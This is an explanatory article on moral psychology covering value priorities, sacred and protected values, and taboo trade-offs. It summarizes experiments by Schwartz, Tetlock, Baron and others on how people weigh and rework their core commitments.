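# How people reprioritize core commitments: the evidence from moral psychology

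## What does it mean for a core commitment to gain or lose weight?

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong and how those judgments guide what they do. Part of it concerns what people put first when they cannot have everything they care about. Many people hold a few commitments they say they would never give up for money or convenience, such as a faith, a child's safety or their country's freedom. Such priorities are fairly steady in adult life, but they do change, and events such as emigration, war and serious illness can change them a good deal. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied these changes, often using the same word for different things.

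### Values, preferences and sacred values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Security, kindness and independence are examples. An attitude concerns a particular thing, such as a new road or a political party, while a person who values security considers it when judging the road, voting and choosing a job. Roccas and Sagiv (2017), in *Values and Behavior*, add that nearly everyone finds nearly all values at least somewhat worthwhile. Even power, which ranks near the bottom in most societies, averages about 2.4 on a scale where 0 means "not important" and 3 means "important". So people differ more in how they rank values than in which ones they hold. A value priority is the importance a person gives one value relative to their other values.

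A preference is a ranking of options. Someone who picks a dull, safe job over an exciting, risky one has shown a preference, perhaps because they value security or because they have a mortgage to pay. Economists distinguish the preferences people state from the ones their choices reveal. The difference matters a lot for moral commitments, because people break them. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) treats values as the criteria a person endorses on reflection, so someone who discovers that they have acted against a value may regret the act and keep the value.

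Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, so that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. On their account, even making the comparison does damage, so a father who calculates what his daughter is worth in money has already failed as a father, however large the sum. They also caution that members may not treat the value as infinitely important in their actual choices, even though the community declares that it is.

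Jonathan Baron calls much the same thing a "protected value". Lim and Baron illustrate it by asking how many animal species people should allow to die out each year. Someone with a protected value typically answers none, under any circumstances. Both terms refer to a value that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods, however large the benefit. Researchers call a choice between such a value and an ordinary one a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two such values a tragic trade-off.

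### The circle of ten values

Schwartz sorts the goals people pursue into ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict. Nine of the ten fall into four clusters, listed here in their order around the circle.

| Cluster | Basic values | What the person pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and of nature; the welfare of people close to them |
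| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Inherited customs; restraint and respect for norms; safety and stability |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Status and control; success by social standards |
| Openness to change | Stimulation, self-direction | Novelty and challenge; independent thought and action |

The tenth value, hedonism, sits between achievement and stimulation and shares elements of both clusters. Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and conservation lies opposite openness to change. Roccas and Sagiv count more than 200 samples from over 70 countries that support this arrangement, though the pattern is clearer in more developed societies.

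When one value becomes more important to someone, we can expect opposing values to become less important, because acting on one often means going against the other. Suppose a manager tells an employee to do something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but goes against self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. If conformity and self-direction have both recently become more important to the employee, every such order will leave them torn. Bardi, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that one such episode changes little, but that repeated discomfort eventually makes one of the two values less important. They followed people over time in four studies, across different countries and walks of life, and found that increases in one value went with slight increases in neighbouring values and decreases in opposing ones.

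*Value incoherence precedes value change*, an analysis of 13 samples with 7,126 children and adolescents, similarly found that when participants' values fitted the circle poorly at the start, their values changed more afterwards. This fits the idea that inner conflict drives change, although careless answers at the start could also produce some of the pattern.

When one value gains weight, the values opposite it on Schwartz's circle fall relative to the person's other values. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) found that between 76% and 100% of the correlations among raw ratings of the ten values were positive in five samples, so people who rate one value highly tend to rate the others highly too. To measure priorities, researchers usually "centre" the ratings by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their scores. The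 ten centred scores must sum to zero, so they cannot all rise together, and some opposition follows from arithmetic alone. But arithmetic does not determine which values fall when security rises, and that is the part of Schwartz's theory that data could refute.

Behavioural evidence also supports looking at relative importance. Schwartz describes a laboratory game in which 90 participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. The cooperative choice was to keep slightly less so that the partner got the most. Among participants who scored high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three groups, including the group that scored high on both values, between 35% and 43% cooperated.

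### Three formal pictures of priority

The circle gives the order of a person's values and leaves open how much of one they would give up for another. Take a voter who has to judge plans that trade old forest for jobs. On the simplest picture she adds up a weighted sum for each plan,

V = (weight of forest × hectares saved) + (weight of jobs × jobs created),

and picks the plan with the highest total. If the forest has a weight of 4 and jobs a weight of 1, a hectare is worth four jobs to her. She will accept felling a hectare for five jobs and reject it for three. Here "gaining weight" has a literal meaning: the exchange rate goes up, from four jobs to forty, perhaps. However high it goes, some number of jobs would still be enough.

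Under a strict ordering, the voter compares the plans on forest first and looks at jobs only if the plans tie. No number of jobs makes up for any loss of forest, which is what Baron and Leshner mean when they say a protected value has an infinite rate of substitution. Because the forest already has absolute priority over everything ranked below it, it cannot gain weight and can only change rank. Taken literally, the ordering has the awkward result that the lower value almost never counts, since real plans hardly ever tie exactly on the higher one. Baron and Leshner point out that it also causes a problem for public decisions, because a single respondent who puts an infinite value on a forest makes the average across all respondents infinite, whatever the others said.

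Many people's commitments probably work more like a threshold, where a value is untouchable until the stakes pass some limit. Philosophers have developed this idea in most detail for moral duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* contrasts an absolute duty, which holds even if disaster follows, with one that gives way once the consequences are bad enough. On a threshold view, if the limit lies between two lives and a thousand, a person may not torture one innocent to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. The limit may be the same for every duty, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that much less would justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

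Critics ask why the limit should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred, and nobody has a very good answer. A different weakness of the sliding version is that it may produce the same verdicts as a weighted sum that gives extra weight to one's own wrongdoing, in which case the voter does have an exchange rate.

Thresholds make change hard to detect. Below the limit, a person with a threshold answers exactly like a person with a strict ordering. If the voter's limit drops from a million jobs to ten thousand, her commitment has weakened greatly, but she will still answer "no" to every question about a plan with a few hundred jobs.

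All three pictures compare outcomes, whereas sacred values often concern acts. According to Baron and Leshner, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even when the purchase would not affect any trees. In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, the economists Chen and Schonger (2022) devised a choice test for this sort of motive. Participants decided how much money to give to an aid organisation and sealed the decision in an envelope. With a known probability, the experimenters opened the envelope and carried out the decision; otherwise they shredded it unread and applied a fixed division.

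If a decision d takes effect with probability p, a person who cares only about outcomes maximises p × u(d) plus a constant, where u(d) is how good the outcome of d is. The value of p does not affect which d they choose. A person who cares only about doing the right thing maximises some function b(d) that does not depend on p, so p does not affect their choice either. But a person with both motives maximises p × u(d) + b(d), so duty has more influence on their choice as p shrinks. In the laboratory, people became 50% more charitable as the decision became more hypothetical, and in an online version, 33%. So at least some participants were weighing duty against cost, which a person who always put duty first would not do. Giving to charity is hardly sacred for most people, though, and a firmer commitment might well not change in this way.

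### Four changes that can look alike

Suppose the same voter signed a petition against felling any of the forest, then two years later voted for a plan to fell part of it. At least four things could explain the change.

Her weights may have changed. The local mill has closed, jobs matter more to her than they did, and she now wants a hundred jobs per hectare instead of four hundred. Or the forest may have lost its sacred status, so that she will now name a number of jobs she would accept for it, when before she refused any number. A change of status need not alter the order of her values. She may still care about nature more than anything else, and a person can also start to treat as sacred something that she ranks fairly low on a questionnaire.

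She may also have kept the same values and learned something new. If a beetle is going to kill the trees anyway, voting to fell them does the forest little extra harm. Baron and Leshner allowed for this in one of their questionnaires, where respondents could say that exceptions to a value are imaginable but do not occur in the real world. They do not count that answer as a true protected value, because a person who gives it should yield when a real exception arises.

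Finally, she may have changed her mind about what protecting a forest involves, and now think it includes clearing diseased trees. Shifts of this kind are easy to mistake for inconsistency. Baron and Leshner cite an American survey in which 89% of respondents said they believed in free speech for all, whatever people's views, but only 29% would let groups such as the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. They don't treat this as a plain contradiction, since a person can believe in free speech without thinking that it includes a right to airtime. Roccas and Sagiv note that people have appealed to equality both for and against affirmative action. Some philosophers go further and hold that "do not murder innocents" is short for a much longer rule that includes its exceptions. But then almost any lapse can pass for an exception that was there all along. Researchers who study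 illness have a related problem, which they call response shift, where the meaning of a patient's self-rating changes between two measurements.

To tell these apart, a researcher has to fix the facts of the case, state what the value requires in it, and then vary how much people must give up to follow the value. Few studies do all three.

### How researchers measure priorities

Rating scales are the most common instrument. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 or 57 items such as "equality" or "pleasure" as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which suits children and people with little schooling better, respondents read short descriptions of people and say how much each person is like them. Ratings are quick to collect, but they bunch towards the top, and people use the numbers differently.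 Centring, which subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings, deals with both problems but discards the average. Borg and Bardi argue that a high average can reflect a real tendency to live by values more than others do. Centring would also erase the change if all of a person's values came to matter more at once.

More fundamentally, a rating doesn't measure how much of one thing a person would give up for another. If someone rates nature 6 and wealth 3, we still don't know how much money would compensate them for the loss of a given area of forest. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, found that judgments of importance often ignore the quantity at stake.

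Forced comparisons avoid the bunching. Ranking a long list is tiring, and it treats the gap between second and third place as equal to the gap between fifteenth and sixteenth. Best-worst surveys are easier for respondents. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) used a version in which people saw 21 sets of five values and picked the most and least important in each. Each value appeared five times and shared a set with every other value once. A value's score depends on how often a person chose it as most important compared with least important. This gives a clean order, but someone who picks a value as most important every time may still be willing to give it up for money.

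Researchers test whether people hold a commitment sacred by asking them directly. Baron and Leshner read people a list of acts, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and asked whether each was "never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits" or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The answers show who says they would refuse whatever the benefits, but they don't distinguish someone who would cut down the forest for ten jobs from someone who would require ten million.

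Conjoint experiments come closest to measuring a weight. Respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. For example, one plan might fell 50 hectares of forest, create 200 jobs and raise taxes, while another fells nothing, creates 20 jobs and leaves taxes alone. After many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that a package is chosen, and the ratio of two such effects is an exchange rate between the features. Baron and Leshner list conjoint analysis among the methods that protected values disrupt. The estimate averages respondents who refuse all felling with others who would bargain, so a sample of one-third refusers and two-thirds bargainers can yield much the same result as one where everybody would accept felling in return for a large but finite benefit.

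Most of these answers also require no sacrifice from the respondent. If Chen and Schonger are right that duty counts for more when a decision is unlikely to take effect, surveys will tend to make people look more principled than their choices would.

### Averages, individuals and ranks

Researchers can mean several things when they say that values have changed or stayed the same. Mean-level change is a change in a group's average. Individual-level change is a change in one person's priorities between two measurements. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to each other. When it is high, the people who cared most about security at the first measurement tend to care most about it at the second. Researchers usually express rank-order stability as a correlation between the two measurements.

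An invented example shows how much these can differ. Four people each divide 100 points between security and self-direction, two opposite values on the circle, before and after an upheaval. The table shows the points each person gives to security.

| Person | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70 | 45 | −25 |
| Omar | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Lena | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Tom | 30 | 55 | +25 |
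| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 |

All four have reversed their priorities. Ruth and Omar used to put security first and now put self-direction first, and Lena and Tom have gone the other way. The typical person's score moved by more than 22 points, yet a study that reported only the average would find no change. The correlation between the two columns is −0.8, so the rank order has nearly reversed. If the upheaval had instead added 15 points to everyone's score, the average would have risen from 50 to 65, but the correlation would have been 1, and a study that reported only the correlation would have made these people's values look completely stable.

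Real studies fall between these extremes. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, measured the values of 465 high-school students four times over three years, using a later version of Schwartz's theory that splits the ten values into 19. On average, dominance over people and care for nature became more important relative to the other values, while benevolence and hedonism became less important. When students were ranked against one another on each value, the correlations between their ranks over time ran from .30 to .56. Each student's own ordering of the 19 values had an average correlation over time of .66, which dropped to .45 for the part of the ordering that set the student apart from the others.

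The values a person holds most strongly also tend to be the most stable, which a single correlation for a whole sample can hide. Lake and colleagues followed 2,875 Australian adults over two years and estimated stability separately at different levels of importance. For the value of wealth and material resources, the ordinary correlation was .57, but it was .25 around the 20th percentile of importance and .92 around the 80th. Most of the 20 values they measured showed a similar pattern, but benevolence and security, which this sample rated highest overall, did not clearly follow it. Lake and colleagues suspect that social norms pressure people to act on those two values however much they personally care about them.

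## What happens when people are asked to trade a sacred value for money?

A dinner guest who offers to pay for the meal will probably offend the host, though a restaurant would expect the money. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) explain the difference using Alan Fiske's theory of social relationships, which holds that people deal with one another in four basic ways, each with its own rules about who owes what and which comparisons make sense.

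| Relationship | Rule | Example | What people can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Members give what they can and take what they need | A family | Who belongs and who doesn't |
| Authority ranking | Lower ranks defer to higher ones | An army | Which of two ranks higher |
| Equality matching | People keep things even | Friends who take turns hosting dinner | How much one owes the other |
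| Market pricing | People exchange things at a rate | A shop | How much of one thing another is worth |

In a typical taboo trade-off, someone applies market rules to one of the other three relationships. The host was doing a friend a favour, but the guest treated it as a sale. Similarly, someone who buys votes applies market rules to an election, where each person is supposed to have one vote.

The weighted sum in the previous section needs ratios, and only market pricing uses them. A voter who counts a hectare of forest as worth four jobs is applying market pricing to the forest. A strict ordering needs only ranks, which Fiske and Tetlock associate with authority. So a father may comfortably say that his daughter comes before money, and still be offended when someone asks how much money she is worth.

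The difficulty of comparing a sacred value with money doesn't alone explain the offence, since apples and oranges are also hard to compare, yet shoppers choose between them every week without shame. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that people mind most when someone brings prices into a communal relationship, and much less when someone brings communal rules into a market. For example, a shopkeeper who gives bread to a hungry customer seems kind.

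The rules people apply to a given exchange vary across cultures and over time. Sometime between the Civil War and the First World War, for example, Americans stopped accepting that a man could pay another to do his military service. A researcher could therefore reason in a circle, by seeing what outrages people and then declaring that it must have belonged to a non-market relationship. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, avoided this problem by asking about expectations first. All 20 people surveyed thought a church should run on communal principles, but only 15% thought a credit union should. A separate group of 32 students then rated how acceptable marketing strategies were for each. Hiring consultants to rebrand averaged 5.53 for the credit union and 3.47 for the church, while free child care scored about the same for both.

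### Outrage, and making up for a thought

In the first of five experiments published in 2000, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 student activists between 1991 and 1994, and could classify 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged five ordinary transactions, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine that were illegal in the United States, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a 7-point index that combined anger, harsh judgments of anyone who would allow the deal and a wish to punish them, the illegal deals averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. The libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly minded the illegal deals, as one would expect of people who apply market pricing to nearly everything.

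The students also said how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they saw the list of deals and half afterwards. Among liberals, willingness averaged 4.35 for those who answered before and 5.68 for those who answered after. Among conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which a person who has merely thought about a taboo trade-off tries to reaffirm the value it threatened. The order made no difference to libertarians, who liked the idea of such sales, or to Marxists, who were keen to stop them.

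### The hospital administrator

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. Johnny, aged five, needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation will cost the hospital $1,000,000, which Robert could instead spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, a six-year-old boy is just as ill, and there is only one liver, so Robert can save only one child. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and decided only after much time and thought. All participants then learned what he chose.

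Each participant read one of eight versions, which combined two types of trade-off, two styles of deliberation and two outcomes. The table shows average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Trade-off | Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo | Kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic | Saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
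| Tragic | Saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants thought worse of Robert if he deliberated for a long time when choosing between a child and money. Even if he saved Johnny in the end, they were much more outraged when he agonised over the decision than when he made it at once. But when he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him for taking a long time, and which boy he saved hardly mattered. Presumably a quick decision seemed callous when a child was going to die either way.

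Participants' wish to punish Robert, by dismissing him or ending a friendship with him, followed much the same pattern. Their willingness to help a campaign for organ donation differed slightly. It was highest when Robert had thought for a long time about the money, and nearly as high when he then saved Johnny as when he didn't. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to condemn a man who had done the right thing, but felt uneasy that he had nearly chosen otherwise. They also allow that the story may simply have reminded people of the need for donors. However, both versions mentioned the shortage of organs, and more people volunteered after reading the taboo one, so a reminder alone can't explain the difference.

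The experiment's best-known result is hard to interpret because Robert's slow decisions were always difficult and his quick ones always easy. Participants may have objected to how torn he was rather than how long he took. An administrator who spent a month checking the figures but never doubted that he would save Johnny might have escaped blame.

### How people protect a sacred value

Tetlock and colleagues explain these reactions with their sacred value protection model, which starts from a community whose members treat some value as beyond challenge. *The boundaries of the thinkable* (Tetlock and Oppenheimer, 2008) gives the examples of unborn life among opponents of abortion, property rights among libertarians and honest data among scientists. When someone appears to weigh such a value against an ordinary good, other members think badly of that person, feel anger or contempt, and want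 to punish them. They may also want to punish anyone who won't join in the punishment. The weighing is itself the offence, so the outrage is stronger the longer the person seems to have spent on it.

People who entertain the forbidden thought themselves, even briefly before rejecting it, feel tainted and look for a way to show their loyalty. On this model, outrage and cleansing both reassure people that they are decent and help defend the community's rule. Older theories of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, usually required that a person had done something wrong, but on this model reading a questionnaire is enough to make someone feel tainted.

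The model isn't restricted to money, and Tetlock and colleagues used their other three experiments to look for the same reactions in other areas. Two concerned base rates, or how common something is in a group. In one, 199 students judged an insurance executive who had to decide whether to sell home insurance in three safe towns and three risky ones. Some read that 85% of the people in the risky towns were Black. Those who read this and had liberal views on race supported charging everyone the same price more strongly than any other group did (6.60 out of 9, against 4.94 for the next highest). They were no more likely than others to dispute the risk figures, but they thought the company should not use them even if they were accurate.

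In the other insurance experiment, 330 participants set the premiums themselves, and some then learned that the high-risk district was mostly Black. Of the 52 liberals who learned this, 27 cut their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The liberals who learned this were also more interested in attending a rally for racial equality and Black cultural events, scoring 13.8 out of 18 on the two items combined, compared with 10.6 for liberals who had heard nothing about race.

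The fifth experiment used speculation about history instead of prices and statistics. Its 225 students considered either claims about the life of Jesus, such as that he would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary, or claims with the same logic about ordinary people. Christian fundamentalists were far more outraged by the claims about Jesus (5.40 against 3.31), and afterwards expressed stronger intentions to support religious causes. Since both sets of claims used the same logic, their objection was to applying it to Jesus.

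The reactions are fairly general, but some details fit the model poorly. If cleansing repairs a specific breach, people who have already repaired it should need less cleansing. Yet the liberals who could correct their premiums straight away were just as eager to attend the rally as those who had to wait. They also became more willing to help search for a missing student, which has nothing to do with race. That fits Claude Steele's rival theory of self-affirmation better, since he holds that any good deed can restore a person's sense of being good. The studies also measured cleansing only by what people said they would do, and nobody had to attend the rally.

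None of the five experiments appears to have a published direct replication. This is a real weakness given how often researchers cite the hospital study, which had fewer than 30 participants per version. The nearest later work is Hanselmann and Tanner's *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, which compared taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs in two experiments. They proposed that a sacred value can make a choice easier by ruling out one of the options, and found that how difficult people considered a decision and how bad they felt about it followed different patterns. That fits the idea that the right response to a taboo trade-off is an immediate no. But Hanselmann and Tanner studied how decisions feel, so their results don't show whether observers would again punish a slow administrator.

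### Describing the same exchange differently

People give in more easily than their outrage suggests. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that they often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. To make it seem routine, an official might point out that no car or train can be perfectly safe, so everyone already accepts some danger in return for lower cost. To make it seem tragic, the official might say that the money for one patient's treatment could save several other patients. Robert's choice would also have looked tragic if the story had said how many lives the hospital could save with better equipment and doctors.

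Another method is to present the exchange as part of a different kind of relationship. When critics accused President Clinton of selling nights in the White House's Lincoln Bedroom to campaign donors, he replied that friends do favours for friends. *Sacred vs. Pseudo-Sacred Values*, by Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, describes an experiment that McGraw and Tetlock published in 2005. It found that presenting the stays as favours between friends considerably reduced people's outrage, especially among Democrats. A related experiment concerned a rich student in a shared house who wanted a poorer housemate to do his chores. Observers thought less badly of him if he paid the housemate's share of the electricity bill than if he paid the housemate directly.

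McGraw and colleagues tested whether describing a real practice differently changes how much it distresses people. American Catholic churches with too few priests were sending requests for Masses to priests in India, along with part of the donation. The study had 101 students read about this. Distress averaged 2.81 on a 7-point scale among those who also read that all priests are the same in God's eyes, 3.78 among those who read that the Church was matching supply with demand, and 4.00 among those who read no justification. The market wording did not increase distress, presumably because outsourcing already sounds like business.

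Redescribing a trade does not win everyone over. *Tetlock and Taboo*, an Econlib post about Tetlock's earlier research, reports that 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoptions. Their main worries were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that desperation would drive the poor to sell, and that there might be better solutions. When Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed, 60% remained opposed.

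Officials have good reason to choose their words carefully. Fiske and Tetlock expect those who must make taboo trade-offs to obscure them, postpone them or pass them to someone else, and think that explaining them openly is probably the least effective way to avoid blame. Some of Tetlock's other results, which the Econlib post also covers, support this. Politicians who acknowledged that abortion involves a complex trade-off lost trust on their own side and gained almost none from opponents. Negotiators in conflicts over sacred land and pollsters who ask Ukrainians about concessions face the same choices of wording.

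### Does the value change, or does the trade-off disappear from view?

If people object less to an exchange when it is described differently, their acceptance alone doesn't show whether their values have changed. They may now care less about health, for example, relative to a company's profits. Or they may care as much as before but not notice that anyone is trading health for profit.

Two of McGraw and colleagues' experiments favour the second reading. In one, 193 students read about the outsourced Masses while remembering an eight-digit number. Some students had one digit repeated, which takes little effort to remember, and the rest had a string of different digits. The difference in distress between the market and communal wordings was 0.61 points with the easy number and 1.50 with the hard one. If the communal wording worked by giving people a reason to rethink their priorities, distraction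 should have narrowed this difference.

In the other experiment, 158 adults judged a drug company that raised the price of one medicine to cover its losses on another. The company said it needed the money either for research that benefits everyone or for record profits. Distress averaged 4.97 with the research wording and 5.86 with the profit wording. But some participants had first completed a supposedly separate task in which they planned how to persuade a busy friend to help them. Once they were thinking about persuasion, the research wording no longer reduced distress, and the two averages were 5.29 and 5.21.

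The evidence isn't strong, because the crucial interaction is only just significant in both experiments (F values of 4.1 and 4.2, or p of about .04, although the article prints p < .001 for the first). The persuasion task also came before the company's explanation, so the result shows that wary readers resist a redescription, but not whether people who had already accepted one would change their minds when somebody pointed out the trade-off.

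People also sometimes seem to prefer not to see the trade-off. McGraw, Davis and colleagues found in *The price of not putting a price on love* that people buying things for weddings and funerals searched less for cheaper items and were less willing to haggle. A couple who don't ask for a discount on their rings pay more, but they don't have to decide what their love is worth in money.

Some redescriptions work in a third way, by changing what people believe about the facts. A company that spends its extra revenue on research is doing something different from one that gives it to investors, so a person could reasonably object less to the first without any change in values. The people who came to accept organ markets had learned that the poor would get vouchers. Tragic descriptions are the clearest case, because they reveal a loss of life that nobody had mentioned. None of these experiments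 shows that redescription made a sacred value matter less, and none measured how much of that value people would give up before and after the redescription.

A choice experiment could do that. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, extended the usual statistical model of choice with a separate penalty for taboo trade-offs. In simplified form, and measured in euros, a health policy is worth

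V = (w × lives saved) + (q × quality of life) − cost − (t × T),

where T is 1 if the policy is cheaper than the alternative but worse for patients, and 0 otherwise. The weight w is what a respondent will pay per life, and t is what they will pay to avoid making that kind of exchange at all. Researchers could give two groups the same policies in different words and then estimate both numbers. If redescription changes the value itself, w should fall and stay lower when the same people later face plainly worded choices. If it hides the trade-off, w should hold steady while t falls, and t should recover once the wording makes the exchange obvious. To rule out a change in beliefs, both groups would need to know exactly where the money goes.

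In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) asked 651 Dutch adults to choose between organ transplant policies that differed in deaths, patients' quality of life and monthly insurance premiums. Some respondents first read a script which warned that people in surveys overstate what they would pay and asked them to think about real costs. Without the script, respondents would pay €3.72 a month to save 100 patients. The script reduced this by €0.93, or by €1.33 when a follow-up question reinforced it. The average taboo penalty was close to zero without the script and did not change significantly with it.

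That average concealed a difference between religious and non-religious people. Without the script, religious respondents would pay €3.79 a month to avoid a taboo trade-off. The figure for non-religious respondents was −€2.90, so if anything they leaned towards the cheaper policy. With the script, the religious respondents' figure dropped to roughly zero. Smeele and colleagues interpret this as a change in the valuations people express, not in their convictions. They changed the instructions but not the descriptions of the policies, so their results can't settle what redescription does. The results do show that researchers can estimate the weight and the penalty separately. The formula still treats the taboo as a fixed cost that a large enough saving would outweigh, so it doesn't fit someone who would refuse at any price.

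## Are sacred values as absolute as people say?

Many people tell researchers they would refuse some exchanges however good the terms. Jonathan Baron and his colleagues, working mostly with students, found that a fair number of these refusals weaken under mild questioning. Another group asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students about land, Jerusalem and the right of return. Those who held an issue sacred were more hostile to a compromise when it also offered them money or another benefit.

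### Rules about acts

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) argued that people refuse absolutely to trade away some values because they follow rules about actions. If that is right, someone who follows the rule "do not destroy forests" would think clearing a small forest is as bad as clearing a large one, care especially about her own part in it, and regard the rule as a moral duty. She would also get angry at the idea of a trade and tell herself that nobody really needs to make one. In five studies, all these reactions tended to accompany a refusal to trade. This held even when the experimenters could not know which values a participant was answering about, so a wish to look principled can't be the whole explanation.

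Lim and Baron found the same pattern among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, who judged 20 actions such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. When students opposed an action absolutely, 84% said it was wrong even to own an investment in a company or government that did it, compared with 51% when they opposed it but allowed for exceptions. They were also more likely to say that anyone who called the action necessary was just looking out for their own interests (85% against 60%). But they were less likely to say that the action was worse if twice as many people did it (36% against 50%). Stronger opposition alone wouldn't explain that last result, since people who oppose an action more strongly should presumably be more bothered when more people do it.

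Anger seems to accompany these rules but not to be their only source. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, Baron and Ritov (2009) changed people's apparent emotional reactions without changing their protected values.

In Lim and Baron's study, students ruled out the actions absolutely in 54.5% of their answers. That many absolute rules would be hard to live by, which is one reason to doubt that all of them were as firm as they sounded.

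### Asking people for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that people call a value absolute without stopping to look for exceptions, much as they might agree that all apples are red. In the first of seven experiments, an interviewer read 13 acts to 50 students, who ruled out 57% of them whatever the benefits. The interviewer then asked the students to imagine a benefit that would make each act they had ruled out acceptable. They thought of one about half the time, but withdrew only about a tenth of their original refusals.

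In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants looked for exceptions to four of eight acts but not to the other four, which served as a comparison. Absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% for the acts they reconsidered and barely changed for the rest (46% to 47%). So the exercise had an effect, but it didn't carry over to people's other values.

Across that whole experiment, participants reconsidered 51 absolute refusals and thought of exceptions to 33. In 20 of the 33, they would sacrifice some of a thing to save more of the same thing, such as one species to save several. Baron and Leshner point out that earlier questions about such trades may have suggested the idea. Someone who would let two species die out to save twenty also hasn't agreed to let one die out for money. In another experiment, participants could tick the circumstances that would make an act acceptable. They ticked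 "it saves a human life" in 30% of cases and "there are economic benefits" in only 11%.

People also usually accepted trade-offs between two protected values. Participants imagined that they were president and had to cut one of two programmes they had said they would protect, such as famine relief and cancer surgery for the poor. In 66% of cases, they thought neither cut would be immoral. But they were more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided when the values were protected than when they were ordinary (23% against 12%), which looks like the wishful thinking that Baron and Spranca predicted.

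### Small risks and small amounts

The clearest inconsistencies appeared when harm became unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The researchers varied the benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the harm, such as killing one in every million people who ate it. For each pairing of benefit and harm, participants rated 16 combinations of probabilities, then said on the next screen whether that harm was ever acceptable. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

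| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People in the right-hand column said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or not even then, yet they had just approved it in 43% of the cases where the risk was smallest. They may have treated one in ten million as zero, in which case they were careless about probability and their value was as absolute as they said. Baron and Leshner tried to check this by also varying the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values became less willing to allow the harm as the number rose, by about as much as everyone else. They would not have done so if they really believed that one violation was as bad as a hundred.

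The order of the questions also mattered. People with protected values allowed the harm 36% of the time if they rated the risks first, but only 18% if they had declared their values beforehand. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

That goes a little further than their data. Most refusals remained after people searched for exceptions, and even at the smallest risk, most people with a protected value still refused the wheat. But the experiments make it hard to accept "never" at face value, at least from someone who has thought about the question for only a few seconds.

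In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin found that people's supposed indifference to quantity depends on how one asks. They gave 74 students problems such as whether to open a dam, which would save 20 species of fish but wipe out some others downstream. Half the students named the largest loss downstream that they would accept. Among them, students with more protected values about the things at stake accepted smaller losses (a correlation of −.57), as in Baron's work. The other students said yes or no to losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species in turn. Here, students with more protected values accepted larger losses to save the 20 (a correlation of .38).

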